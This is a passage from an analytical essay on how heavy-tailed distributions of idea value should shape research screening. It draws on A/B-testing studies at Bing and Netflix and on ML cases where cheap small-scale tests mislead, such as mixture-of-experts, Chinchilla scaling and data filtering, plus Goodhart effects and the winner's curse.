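The most detailed analysis of how a heavy tail should affect testing comes from web companies. They use A/B tests, which show a changed product to randomly chosen users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked how a company should divide a limited number of users among its tests. They concluded that it should run a few large tests if most gains come from typical ideas, and many smaller tests if most come from rare, unpredictable successes.

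An early draft of that paper, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), contains the full model. A firm has a number of ideas and N users. It knows the distribution of true effects but not the effect of any particular idea. Testing an idea on n users gives an estimate of its effect, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is σ/√n. The firm adopts every idea whose expected effect, given its test result, is positive. Its payoff is the sum of the adopted ideas' true effects.

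The average idea is slightly harmful, so without a test the firm would adopt nothing. The value of a test is the expected benefit of being able to adopt the idea if the result is good enough. If Δ is the true effect, this value is

f(n) = E[max(0, E[Δ | test result])].

The best strategy depends on the shape of f for small tests. If f starts almost flat and then gets steeper, the first users in a test add almost nothing, so the firm should concentrate its users on a few ideas. If f rises steeply and then flattens, the firm should spread its users across all its ideas.

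Azevedo and colleagues explain the result with a rough calculation. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above the mean. It will then find almost every idea whose true effect is above seven standard errors, or 7σ/√n. With a Pareto-like tail, the density of effects of size δ is proportional to δ^(−α−1), so the value of these ideas is proportional to

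∫ δ · δ^(−α−1) dδ, from 7σ/√n upwards, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

The value of one more user is the derivative of this expression, which is proportional to n^((α−3)/2). This value starts at zero and rises with n if α is above 3, but starts at infinity and falls if α is below 3. The third moment of the distribution also becomes infinite at α = 3. The full proof requires α above 1 and adds a correction that changes only slowly with n.

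If a firm divides a fixed number of users, N, equally among I ideas, the total value is proportional to I · (N/I)^((α−1)/2). Since N is fixed, the total value is proportional to I^((3−α)/2).

| Tail index α | Value of one small test when its size doubles | Total value of twice as many tests, each half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.05× | 1.90× |
| 1.5 | 1.19× | 1.68× |
| 3 | 2× | 1× |
| 4 | 2.83× | 0.71× |

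When the tail is thin, a small test is too noisy to change the firm's mind about an idea it expects to be useless. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first bit of information is often worth nothing for this reason, but their assumptions ruled out heavy tails. When the tail is heavy, most of the value is in ideas so good that even a small test can detect them. A larger test also detects smaller effects, but these add little value.

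In the model, the best policy is to test every idea but adopt only those that clear a demanding pass mark. As a test gets smaller, the pass mark, measured in standard errors, rises because a modest result is more likely to be luck. A research group should therefore prune very little before the first test and prune strictly after it.

### The evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α using A/B tests from Bing. They removed every test with signs of technical trouble, because a few faulty measurements could look like a heavy tail. This left 1,505 tests, and further exclusions left 1,466. The average test had about 19 million users and ran for 11 days. The main metric was the success rate, the share of searches in which a user found what they were looking for.

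Most measured effects were tiny. The middle half of all effects spanned only 0.036%, compared with 0.085% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 0.063%. The largest effect was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean. Staff at Bing valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The team then separated the true effects from the measurement error by fitting a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Its degrees of freedom correspond to the tail index. The estimated index was 1.15 for the success rate and 0.84, 1.22 and 1.32 for three similar short-term metrics. All four are far below 3, although the theory doesn't cover the value below 1.

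Two metrics of long-term use gave estimates of about 4, which would favour a few large tests. These metrics mattered more to Bing's engineers but are much harder to move. The measured effects on them varied no more than measurement error alone would produce, so the data contain very little information about the true long-term effects. The estimates of 4 are therefore weak evidence of a thin tail. They also don't support applying the short-term result to the outcomes Microsoft cared about most.

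Under the fitted distribution, a test with one million users captures 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that Bing could increase its total gains by 18.49% if it tested 20% more ideas with the same number of users. The simple scaling rule gives almost the same increase, 18.4%, since 1.2 to the power of 0.925 is about 1.184.

Bing could have found many of these extra ideas among those it had rejected. In one part of the company, about 20% of ideas failed an earlier check by human raters and never reached an A/B test. A preliminary analysis suggested that the raters' scores did little to predict how an idea would perform with users, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the rest. But the team had no data on how the rejected ideas would have performed.

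The 18.49% gain depends on the extra ideas being as good as the rest, but dropping the filter could be worthwhile even if they were much worse. If every rejected idea were worthless, testing them all would reduce Bing's total gains by only about 1.4%, because the other tests would be smaller. If tests cost nothing to run, the scaling rule implies that dropping the filter is worthwhile as long as testing a rejected idea is worth at least 7% as much as testing an average one.

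*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter post, quotes a version of the paper in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains and testing 20% more ideas would add 17.05%. According to that version, the extra tests would be profitable even if each had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

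Bing is a mature product with an enormous user base, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending its results to newer products or other fields. But their data show that a heavy tail can exist where nearly all improvements are very small. The controlled tests of Transformer changes found no large gains, but a sample of as many Bing ideas would probably have missed the best one too.

### How adoption costs change the pass mark

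The pass mark after a test depends heavily on the cost of adopting an idea. In 2019, Azevedo and colleagues calculated the pass mark for a typical test of 20 million users and a distribution close to Bing's, with 1.31 degrees of freedom.

| Cost of adoption, as an equivalent change in the metric | Standard errors above zero needed for adoption | Equivalent one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 32% |
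| 0.01% | 2.39 | 0.85% |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | about 0.02% |

A one-sided p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one if the idea had no effect. Companies often adopt ideas with a p-value below 5%. The best threshold is much higher than 5% if adoption is free, and much lower if adoption costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth.

The heavy tail makes the pass mark move this far. Typical ideas have almost no effect, so a modest positive result is probably luck, and even a small adoption cost exceeds its expected value. A result far above the noise is probably real, so the firm should discount it very little. Once the pass mark is high enough to exclude most lucky results, a fivefold increase in cost raises it by only about half.

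A firm that runs small tests and takes the results at face value will therefore be disappointed. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight large replications of well-known website changes. All eight found much smaller effects than previously claimed, probably because the earlier tests were too small.

### Leniency without a heavy tail

A lenient pass mark can be best even when tails are thin. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) worked out the value of a test when true effects follow a normal distribution. In their example, a firm with 1,000 shops wants to test a change that it expects to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5%. The change therefore has only a 16% chance of helping.

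If testing in all 1,000 shops would cost 1% of revenue, the firm should test the change in 110 shops and adopt it if the result is at least 0.57 standard errors above zero, which is a p-value cut-off of about 28%. The usual method would test in 890 shops with a cut-off of 5%, and would lose money on average. The best cut-off is loose even though the firm is pessimistic, because 110 shops give a fairly precise estimate compared with the range of effects the firm considers plausible.

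Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*. They fitted normal distributions to the effects in three of the company's testing programmes. For the first programme, which they studied in most detail, they calculated the best way to divide 250 million users among tests if tests cost nothing. Netflix would do best to run several orders of magnitude more tests, each with far fewer than the usual several million users. The best p-value cut-off was closer to 50% than to 5%, and in some of their simulations a 5% cut-off could lose nearly 80% of the returns.

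This is consistent with the advice to use a few large tests when the tail is thin, because that advice applies only when users are very scarce. With normal effects, a test needs some minimum size before it becomes useful. In the example of the 1,000 shops, each additional shop adds more value than the last only up to the 18th, and less after that. Netflix's tests were far larger than the equivalent size, so dividing its users among more tests would still be worthwhile.

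Sudijono and colleagues show that a company can have good reason to test more ideas and accept weaker evidence even without a heavy tail. They didn't check whether a heavy-tailed distribution would fit their data better, so their results don't show that effects at Netflix are thin-tailed. Anyone who recommends lenient screening because of a heavy tail should check whether having tests that need few resources would justify it anyway.

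Costs weaken the result, as they do at Bing. A 5% cut-off would be right at Netflix if adopting an idea cost about nine times the loss from an average idea. Sudijono and colleagues estimate that this is roughly a year's work for several engineers, which they consider realistic for some ideas. A 5% cut-off would also be right for a firm that weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. A fixed cost per test reduces the best number of tests, but at every cost they tried, the best number stayed well above Netflix's actual number.

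The recommendation changes more if the firm can adopt only one idea. With a fixed number of users, testing more ideas makes each test noisier, and the firm becomes more likely to choose a lucky idea over a good one. For normal effects with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the expected effect of the chosen idea is roughly

μ + τ² · √(2·ln(I) / (τ² + σ²·I/N)).

The logarithm of I grows slowly, while the noise variance σ²·I/N grows in proportion to I. If splitting the users among 1,000 tests would make the noise in each test as large as the spread of true effects, the formula peaks at about 226 tests, and running more would make the final choice worse.

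A heavy enough tail removes this limit. The largest true effect grows as I^(1/α), while the standard error of each test grows only as the square root of I. If α is below 2, the largest effect grows faster than the noise, and testing more ideas keeps helping even though the firm will use only one. Here the tail does determine the strategy, and the dividing line is α = 2 instead of 3.

### From websites to machine learning

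A research group faces a similar choice, with compute in place of users. But several assumptions of these models fit machine learning badly.

| Assumption | Web companies | Machine learning research |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of adopted ideas add up | Most companies run tests in parallel and treat this as roughly true | Gains overlap, and some ideas replace each other |
| A larger test measures the same effect more precisely | True if the test is well run | A larger training run can have a different effect |
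| Testing has no cost except the users | The value of an improvement can far exceed the staff cost of a test | Someone has to implement, debug and tune each idea |
| The firm knows the distribution of effects | Bing had 1,466 comparable tests | Published comparisons cover a few dozen ideas each |
| Errors follow a normal distribution | Reasonable with millions of users | Uncertain with one to three training runs |
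| The firm plans all its tests at once | Reasonable for tests that last whole weeks | A group can extend a promising run or stop a bad one |

The difference between small and large training runs is the most serious. Giving a web test 20 times as many users reduces random error and brings the estimate closer to the true effect. Running an idea 20 times on a small model also reduces random error, but the average still estimates the idea's effect on a small model. The calculation behind the α = 3 condition assumes that a small test can detect the largest effects. If a large winner has no effect in a small model, the group will miss it however many small tests it runs.

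Overlapping gains reduce V. When Gundlach and colleagues combined four Transformer components, the total log gain was between 23% and 78% of the sum of the separate gains, depending on how they measured it. If the winners from a lenient screen overlapped as much, each would be worth only 23% to 78% as much, and the threshold c/V would be 1.3 to 4.4 times as high. A lenient screen could then stop being worth running, even if the distribution of individual gains stayed the same.

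The work of preparing each test also favours stricter screening, because it limits how many ideas a group can spread a fixed amount of compute over. AI coding agents, like the two in Prime Intellect's search, are reducing this work. As they do, the web models' assumption that tests are free becomes more accurate, although the compute for each run still costs money.

A group also has to decide what a compute-equivalent gain is worth to it. Suppose it is planning one large training run, and a test uses 1% of that run's compute. If an idea has gain g, the group can reach the same performance and save a fraction 1 − 1/g of the compute. Or it can use all the planned compute and get the performance of a run g times as large, which adds effective compute equal to g − 1 times the planned amount.

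| Gain of a winner | Compute saved, as a share of the large run | Threshold c/V | Effective compute added, as a share of the large run | Threshold c/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 17% | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| 2× | 50% | 2% | 100% | 1% |
| 10× | 90% | 1.1% | 900% | 0.11% |

A group that only wants to save money can save at most the full cost of the run, so the value of an idea to it has no heavy tail even if the gains do. For this group, a 10× idea is worth less than twice as much as a 2× idea. A group that wants the most capable model it can afford may value the 10× idea nine times as highly as the 2× idea, so it should be willing to test much less promising ideas to find one. If the idea will also improve later runs, V is higher for both groups and their thresholds are lower.

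## Which large winners does a cheap test miss?

A small test can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is random error that averages out over repeated runs, while bias stays the same however many times a group runs the test. Noise rarely hides a very large effect, but bias can hide an effect of any size.

Suppose a group passes an idea if its measured log gain is above 0.1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. An idea with a true gain of 10× has a log gain of 2.30, so it fails only if noise lowers the measurement by 11 standard deviations. An idea with a gain of 1.2× fails about one test in three. Now suppose the 10× idea works only in large models. In the small test, it needs slightly more compute than the baseline, so its gain there is 0.9×.

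| Runs averaged | Chance that a 1.2× idea passes | Chance that a 10× idea passes | Chance if the 10× idea measures 0.9× in a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | nearly 100% | 15% |
| 4 | 79% | nearly 100% | 2% |
| 16 | 95% | nearly 100% | 0.002% |

More runs help the group keep small winners, but they also make the group more likely to drop the large winner in the last column, because that idea can pass only when noise raises its score, and averaging over more runs reduces the noise.

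### Gains that grow with compute

The best-measured example of a gain that depends on scale is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no amount of compute removes. To bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, they put the gain at about 77×. They fitted a power law to each network, where C is training compute:

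Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The LSTM's smaller coefficient helps it at low compute, and the Transformer's larger exponent helps it at high compute. The two curves cross where the right-hand sides are equal:

C = (86.2 / 39.7)^(1/(0.093 − 0.067)) ≈ 10^13 operations.

The LSTM would be better below that point. Above it, the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is now the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

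The fits use only runs above 10^16 operations, so nobody knows whether the real curves cross near 10^13. The 29× figure is also partly extrapolated, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches that loss only with more compute than the team's largest LSTM run used. The experiments do show that the Transformer was already well ahead in very small models, so a small-scale test would have kept it but badly underestimated its value.

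Suppose another idea's curve differs from the baseline's in slope as much as the Transformer's does, but the two curves cross at 10^19 operations. In a test at 10^18, the idea would need almost twice the baseline's compute to match its performance, and most groups would drop it. At 10^24 it would have a gain of 25×. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale.

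Most of the components they tested don't behave like this. Reverting four parts of the modern Transformer to older versions barely changed the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089, so a small test gives a fair idea of what those parts are worth. However, the field had already adopted all the components tested. It is less likely to adopt an idea that loses in small models, so the sample probably makes such ideas look rarer than they are.

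### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are an example of a later winner that loses the small test. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, report more than 2,000 training runs that compare the two at equal computation per token. With 50 million active parameters or more, even poorly chosen mixture-of-experts designs often beat the dense model. With 10 or 20 million, every mixture-of-experts configuration failed to beat it.

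Repeating the small runs would not have changed this result, because the standard deviation of the loss across five random seeds was close to zero. Li and colleagues suspected that the small models had too little training data, so they gave the 10-million-parameter models 20 times as much and the 20-million-parameter models five times as much. The results then resembled those of the 50-million-parameter models, which used a similar amount of compute. The compute budget had therefore biased the small test, and a group could have corrected this bias without building a larger model.

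Two other teams estimated how the gain grows from there. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the compute-equivalent gain. For a very sparse design that activates 3.1% of its experts, the formula gives about 3× at 10^18 operations and just over 7× at 10^22. The team checked the second figure by training a similar sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, although the dense model used more than seven times the compute. The dense model learned faster at first, so a test that stopped early would have favoured it.

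*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated a gain of 20× at 10^20 operations, rising above 40× beyond 10^25. Tian and colleagues' formula gives only about 4.5× at 10^20. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's sparser models and partly to its use of the same training settings at every compute budget, whereas they adjusted theirs to each one.

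An earlier study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found instead that the improvement from routing shrank as models got larger, although its fitted law still predicted a benefit for base models of more than 900 billion parameters. The study trained all its models on the same 130 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues argue that this was unfair to the mixture-of-experts models, which do best with fewer active parameters and more data than dense models. By their fitted rules, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^20 operations uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as the best dense model. With the data fixed, larger models fell further short of the tokens they needed, which could make a growing gain look like a shrinking one. Comparisons between large models can therefore also be biased if the experiment's design favors one side.

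It isn't fully settled whether the gain from extra experts grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) considers when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. Changing the constant of a single power law gives the same gain at every scale, so a small test would be a reliable guide in those cases.

### A gain that vanishes at the scale of the test

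A gain can even fall before it rises, as it did with the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for dividing compute between model size and data. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived for this change gives the following values.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.07× |
| 10^19 | 1.01× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
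| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

A group that compared the two rules at 10^19 operations would have found almost no difference. The rules agree most closely in the range where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, so more tests there would only have confirmed the older rule. The values depend on Chinchilla's formula for loss being exactly right at every scale, so the last row is the least certain.

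Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may depend on scale for a simpler reason. The method rewards a model for correct solutions, so the model has to find some first. If it has a one in ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt and gets 16 attempts per problem, it solves about 81% of the problems at least once. If its chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%, and it has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks such methods probably improve with scale, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

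### Filters that win only in small tests

The advantage of data filtering, by contrast, fades as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, drew about 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with the models trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, the model trained on unfiltered text beat all five if it was trained for long enough.

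This fits Patel and Han's suggestion that small models lack the capacity to absorb poor text, while large ones do worse when a filter leaves them too little text. Mohri and colleagues also added documents whose words were in random order. These documents made the smallest model worse, but most mixtures containing them eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model.

A screen that compares data filters in small models therefore passes a strict filter that will do worse at scale and drops a looser one that will do better. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found such a reversal in models that learn from images with captions. In the shortest training runs, keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 20 times as much training, the order reversed completely.

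For language models, the reversal may be far off. Mohri and colleagues project that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens will beat a standard filtered version once training uses about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. This projection extrapolates far beyond their data, since their largest sample was only 10 billion tokens. Filtering is probably still the better choice at today's budgets, so a small test that favours it gives the right answer.

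### Settings that suit the baseline

The first test of a new idea usually uses the baseline's learning rate, batch size and other settings. Researchers may have spent years tuning those settings for the baseline, so the test compares a well-tuned recipe with an untuned one.

The best settings for a mixture-of-experts model can differ from those for a dense model because each expert learns from only some of the tokens. If a router picks four of 64 experts for each token, an expert learns from about one token in 16, while every parameter of a dense model learns from all of them. Tian and colleagues searched for the best settings at budgets from 3×10^17 to 3×10^20 operations and found that, at large budgets, mixture-of-experts models need a much larger batch and a slightly lower learning rate than dense ones.

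We can estimate how much one unsuitable setting hurts performance from the LSTM experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Removing the dropout that an older recipe recommended lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, or from 4.6 to 4.0 after subtracting 1.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, lowering the remaining loss by that much takes about eight times as much compute. The conversion is rough because the two losses come from models of a single size, but it suggests that one inherited setting can cancel the gain from a very good idea.

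This happens because even a large gain in compute produces a modest change in loss. On the Transformer's curve, a 2× gain lowers the remaining loss by 6% and a 10× gain lowers it by 19%. If a poor learning rate raises the remaining loss of the new model by 7%, it hides the 2× gain completely. A 10× gain would still be visible, but it would look like a 5× gain.

Fair tuning takes a lot of compute. To set learning rates, Gundlach and colleagues ran eight short trials at each of 11 model sizes for every architecture, and each trial used 5% of the usual amount of training data. Eight such trials use about 40% as much compute as one full run. Trying eight values of a second setting as well would take 64 trials, which use more compute than three full runs. Even after this tuning, it was unclear whether better settings would narrow the LSTM's gap.

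Poor tuning and small scale can also combine to hide a good idea. If an idea's gain is 1.3× at the size of the test, ordinary tuning mistakes are enough to make it fail, though the same mistakes would hardly matter at a scale where the gain is 100×. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's budgets, so extra compute reduces the skill researchers need to recognise a good idea. This helps only groups that can afford the larger test.

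Tuning can also bias a test in an idea's favour, because the idea's inventors have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the baseline. Published gains may therefore be too high, while a screening group's own measurements of the same ideas may be too low.

### Ideas that arrive before their complements

Some ideas have little value until something else exists, such as suitable hardware, more data or a second idea. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described mixtures of experts in 1991. In their version every expert processed every input during training, so adding experts also added computation. The idea reached large language models only in 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed a layer of experts between LSTM layers and activated just a few of them for each token.

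Li and colleagues' results suggest why the earlier form would have failed a modern screen. When they split a layer into two, four or eight smaller parts and kept all the parts active, the model got worse at every size they tried. They attribute the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs mainly to the extra parameters that stay inactive for any given token. Those parameters add little computation but take up memory, so the idea becomes useful only when memory is plentiful.

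Choosing only a few experts creates another problem. A router that starts to favour some experts trains them more, which makes it favour them further, and the others learn almost nothing. A common remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

N · Σ f_i · P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its share of the router's total probability. If the router treats 64 experts equally, the penalty is 1. If it sends everything to one expert, the penalty is 64. A group that tested sparse routing without any such remedy might have concluded that the extra experts were useless.

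Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep neural networks are one of her main examples. Their basic methods existed long before graphics chips, originally designed for video games, made it practical to train them at a useful size. A researcher who tested a deep network on the ordinary processors of the 1980s would have correctly measured what it could do on those processors, but not what it could do on later hardware.

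It is debatable whether rejecting an idea because its complement is missing counts as a false negative. If the complement doesn't exist yet, the idea isn't a winner at the time of the test, and the group is right not to spend more on it, but wrong to treat the result as permanent. If both ideas exist, testing each one alone can produce an ordinary false negative. Testing every pair would avoid this error, but 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs.

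### Ideas that people reject without a test

A person's opinion is a screen that needs no compute. A researcher can decide that an idea isn't worth running, or a reviewer can recommend against publishing it. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so an idea can fail because it lacks results on large benchmarks or a strong theorem, even if a small experiment tests it well. As an illustration, he invents a study of how language models keep to a topic and predicts the objections reviewers would raise, such as a demand for newer models and longer texts. He doesn't document any real rejections.

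He also discusses the objection that researchers can unconsciously design a small, targeted experiment to confirm what they already believe, whereas a standard benchmark is harder to manipulate. Because results can depend on scale, small experiments can mislead, which gives reviewers another reason to ask for larger ones. But such requests favour authors with the compute to run them, so an idea from a small group may fail for lack of money.

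Reviewers have rejected some large winners. Tomas Mikolov, the lead author of word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors, wrote in 2023 that the ICLR conference had rejected the first word2vec paper ten years earlier. ICLR's published reviews show that it also rejected the paper on Mamba, a well-known alternative to attention, in 2024. In both cases the authors had already released the work online, so these errors of judgement did little to stop other researchers from taking it up.

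Lists of influential papers that were once rejected can't show how good reviewers are, because they leave out the papers that deserved rejection. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which later become influential, and its reviewers accept 95 of those 100. The other five would make an embarrassing list, even though the reviewers did very well. The lists also leave out good ideas that disappeared after a rejection, which are the most harmful false negatives. To judge a screen, we need to know what happened to everything it rejected.

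Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including those the journals rejected, in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015). They counted the citations of the 808 that were eventually published. On average, papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers with lower review scores received fewer than those with higher scores. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

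The journals' screening seems to work for typical papers and fail for the best ones, which is the most harmful combination if value has a heavy tail. But the result shows only that the journals gave no sign of recognising the best papers, not that they were biased against them. Leading medical journals reject the great majority of submissions, and accepting 7% of papers at random would still have missed all 14 about 36% of the time. The result also comes from medicine and measures value by citations, which depend partly on cumulative advantage.

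## When is strict pruning still right?

A lenient screen sends more ideas to a larger test. This helps only if the larger test can separate good ideas from bad ones, and measurement errors can prevent that. These errors do the most damage when very large errors are more common than very large gains.

### Errors with a heavier tail than the value

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) analyses a simple model of this problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In the model, each option has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is an independent measurement error. Thomas and Kwa asked how much true value the highest-scoring options have.

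Whether strict pruning is right depends on the tail of the error. If that tail is lighter than exponential, as it is for a normal distribution, the average true value of the selected options keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the tail is heavy, and heavier than the tail of the true value V by more than a linear factor, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random, because a high threshold then selects only for large errors.

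Power laws show where the linear factor comes from. Let α_V and α_X be the tail indices of value and error, with α_X the smaller. A very high score almost always comes from one extreme component, not from two moderately large ones. Above a high threshold t, the share of scores that come from real value is therefore proportional to

t^(−α_V) / t^(−α_X) = t^(α_X − α_V).

Each of those ideas is worth at least about t, so together they add an amount proportional to t^(1 + α_X − α_V) to the average. This amount shrinks to zero as t grows only if α_V exceeds α_X by more than 1.

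For example, suppose the values of ideas follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, so the average idea is worth 1.5. One group measures them with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. A second group has no such noise, but one test in 20 contains a mistake that inflates the score by an amount that follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1.

| Score above | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
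|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 150 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 2.4 |

In the first group, the best results are the most trustworthy. In the second group, ideas that score above 1,000 are worth less on average than ideas that score above 10, and only about one in 1,600 of the ideas that score above 1,000 is truly worth more than 1,000.

A heavier tail of value weakens this argument for caution. If values have α = 2 and the mistakes stay the same, about 39% of the scores above 1,000 are real, and their average true value is about 780. Such a result can therefore deserve a second test even though it is probably wrong.

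Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the tail of the error also matters when developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from the original model, but this doesn't solve the problem if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

Machine learning has several sources of very large errors. A bug that lets a language model see the word it is supposed to predict can lower its loss more than any real idea could. Test questions can leak into the training data, and the model then repeats memorised answers. A weak baseline inflates the gain of anything a researcher compares with it. For example, a researcher who used the small LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues as a baseline and kept its dropout could have credited a gain of about 8× to any new design that happened to omit dropout.

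Converting losses into compute makes these errors larger, so a leak that removes 30% of the reducible loss can look like a 35× gain. New random seeds don't help, because the leak affects every run.

Experienced testers catch some of these errors because the results are implausible. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a donation box with rounded corners at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The estimated effect was −15%, which staff thought was far too large because such changes normally have effects below 1%. An outside statistician traced it to a bug that let the treatment group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%. A research group that expects an occasional 10× idea can't dismiss a result just because it is large.

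It can check the result, though. In the example with heavy-tailed mistakes, only about three ideas in 1,000 score above 10. If an independent reimplementation takes 20 times as much effort as a first test, checking all of them adds about 6% to the total effort of testing. Heavy-tailed mistakes are therefore a weak reason to run fewer first tests, even though they are a good reason to distrust exceptional results.

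The model also assumes that error and value are independent, which Thomas and Kwa consider unrealistic. They expect complicated proposals to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. A complicated change to a machine learning model is also more likely to contain an unnoticed bug than a one-line change, so a group may reasonably demand more evidence for it.

### The winner's curse

Ordinary noise also makes the ideas that pass a test look better than they are, on average, because the best measured results tend to be the ones that noise raised the most. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

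Its size depends on the tail too. Suppose gains follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, and the measured log gain u has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The relative probability that the true log gain is y is then

e^(−α·y) · e^(−(u − y)²/(2σ²)).

Completing the square gives a bell curve centred on u − α·σ², so the group should subtract α·σ² from the measured log gain. The correction is smaller for small gains, because the true gain can't be below 1× in this model. With σ = 0.2, the best estimates are as follows.

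| Measured gain | Best estimate if α = 1.5 | Best estimate if α = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.44× | 1.24× |
| 3× | 2.8× | 2.3× |
| 10× | 9.4× | 7.6× |

An index of 7 is close to that of the first 20 steps of the NanoGPT speedrun. If a group's ideas resemble those steps, the group is right to be sceptical of a measured 1.5×. If the value of its ideas has a heavy tail, it should accept most results almost at face value, as long as its errors are normally distributed.

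Very small tests exaggerate effects the most. Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in 2023 that rounded buttons raised a website's click-through rate by 55%. Their test had 919 visits, so few that only an increase of about 50% could have reached statistical significance. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites, each with about two million users or more, and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. None was significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is about 0.5%, any significant increase in the original test would have been roughly 100 times too large.

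Most machine learning groups can't run a replication thousands of times larger than the first test. If they have to choose ideas for a large run based on a few noisy small runs, they will often choose ideas that did well by luck, and they will use up a large run on each one that fails.

### Scarce late tests and better screens

A group can run only a few tests near full size because each takes a large share of its compute. Running one means giving up another, which raises the effective value of c and therefore the threshold c/V. If the number of these tests is fixed, a more lenient screen can even lead the group to find fewer winners.

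In the example of 1,000 ideas with ten winners, the lenient screen passes 95% of winners and 30% of duds, and the strict one passes 60% and 5%. The strict screen sends about 55 ideas to a full test, six of them winners. The lenient screen passes about 306, so a group that can run only 55 tests has to choose among them at random and will find only 1.7 winners on average. With so few tests, the group does better to improve its screen than to loosen it.

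Scannell and Bosley made this case about drug research in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 even though research tools improved enormously. For example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

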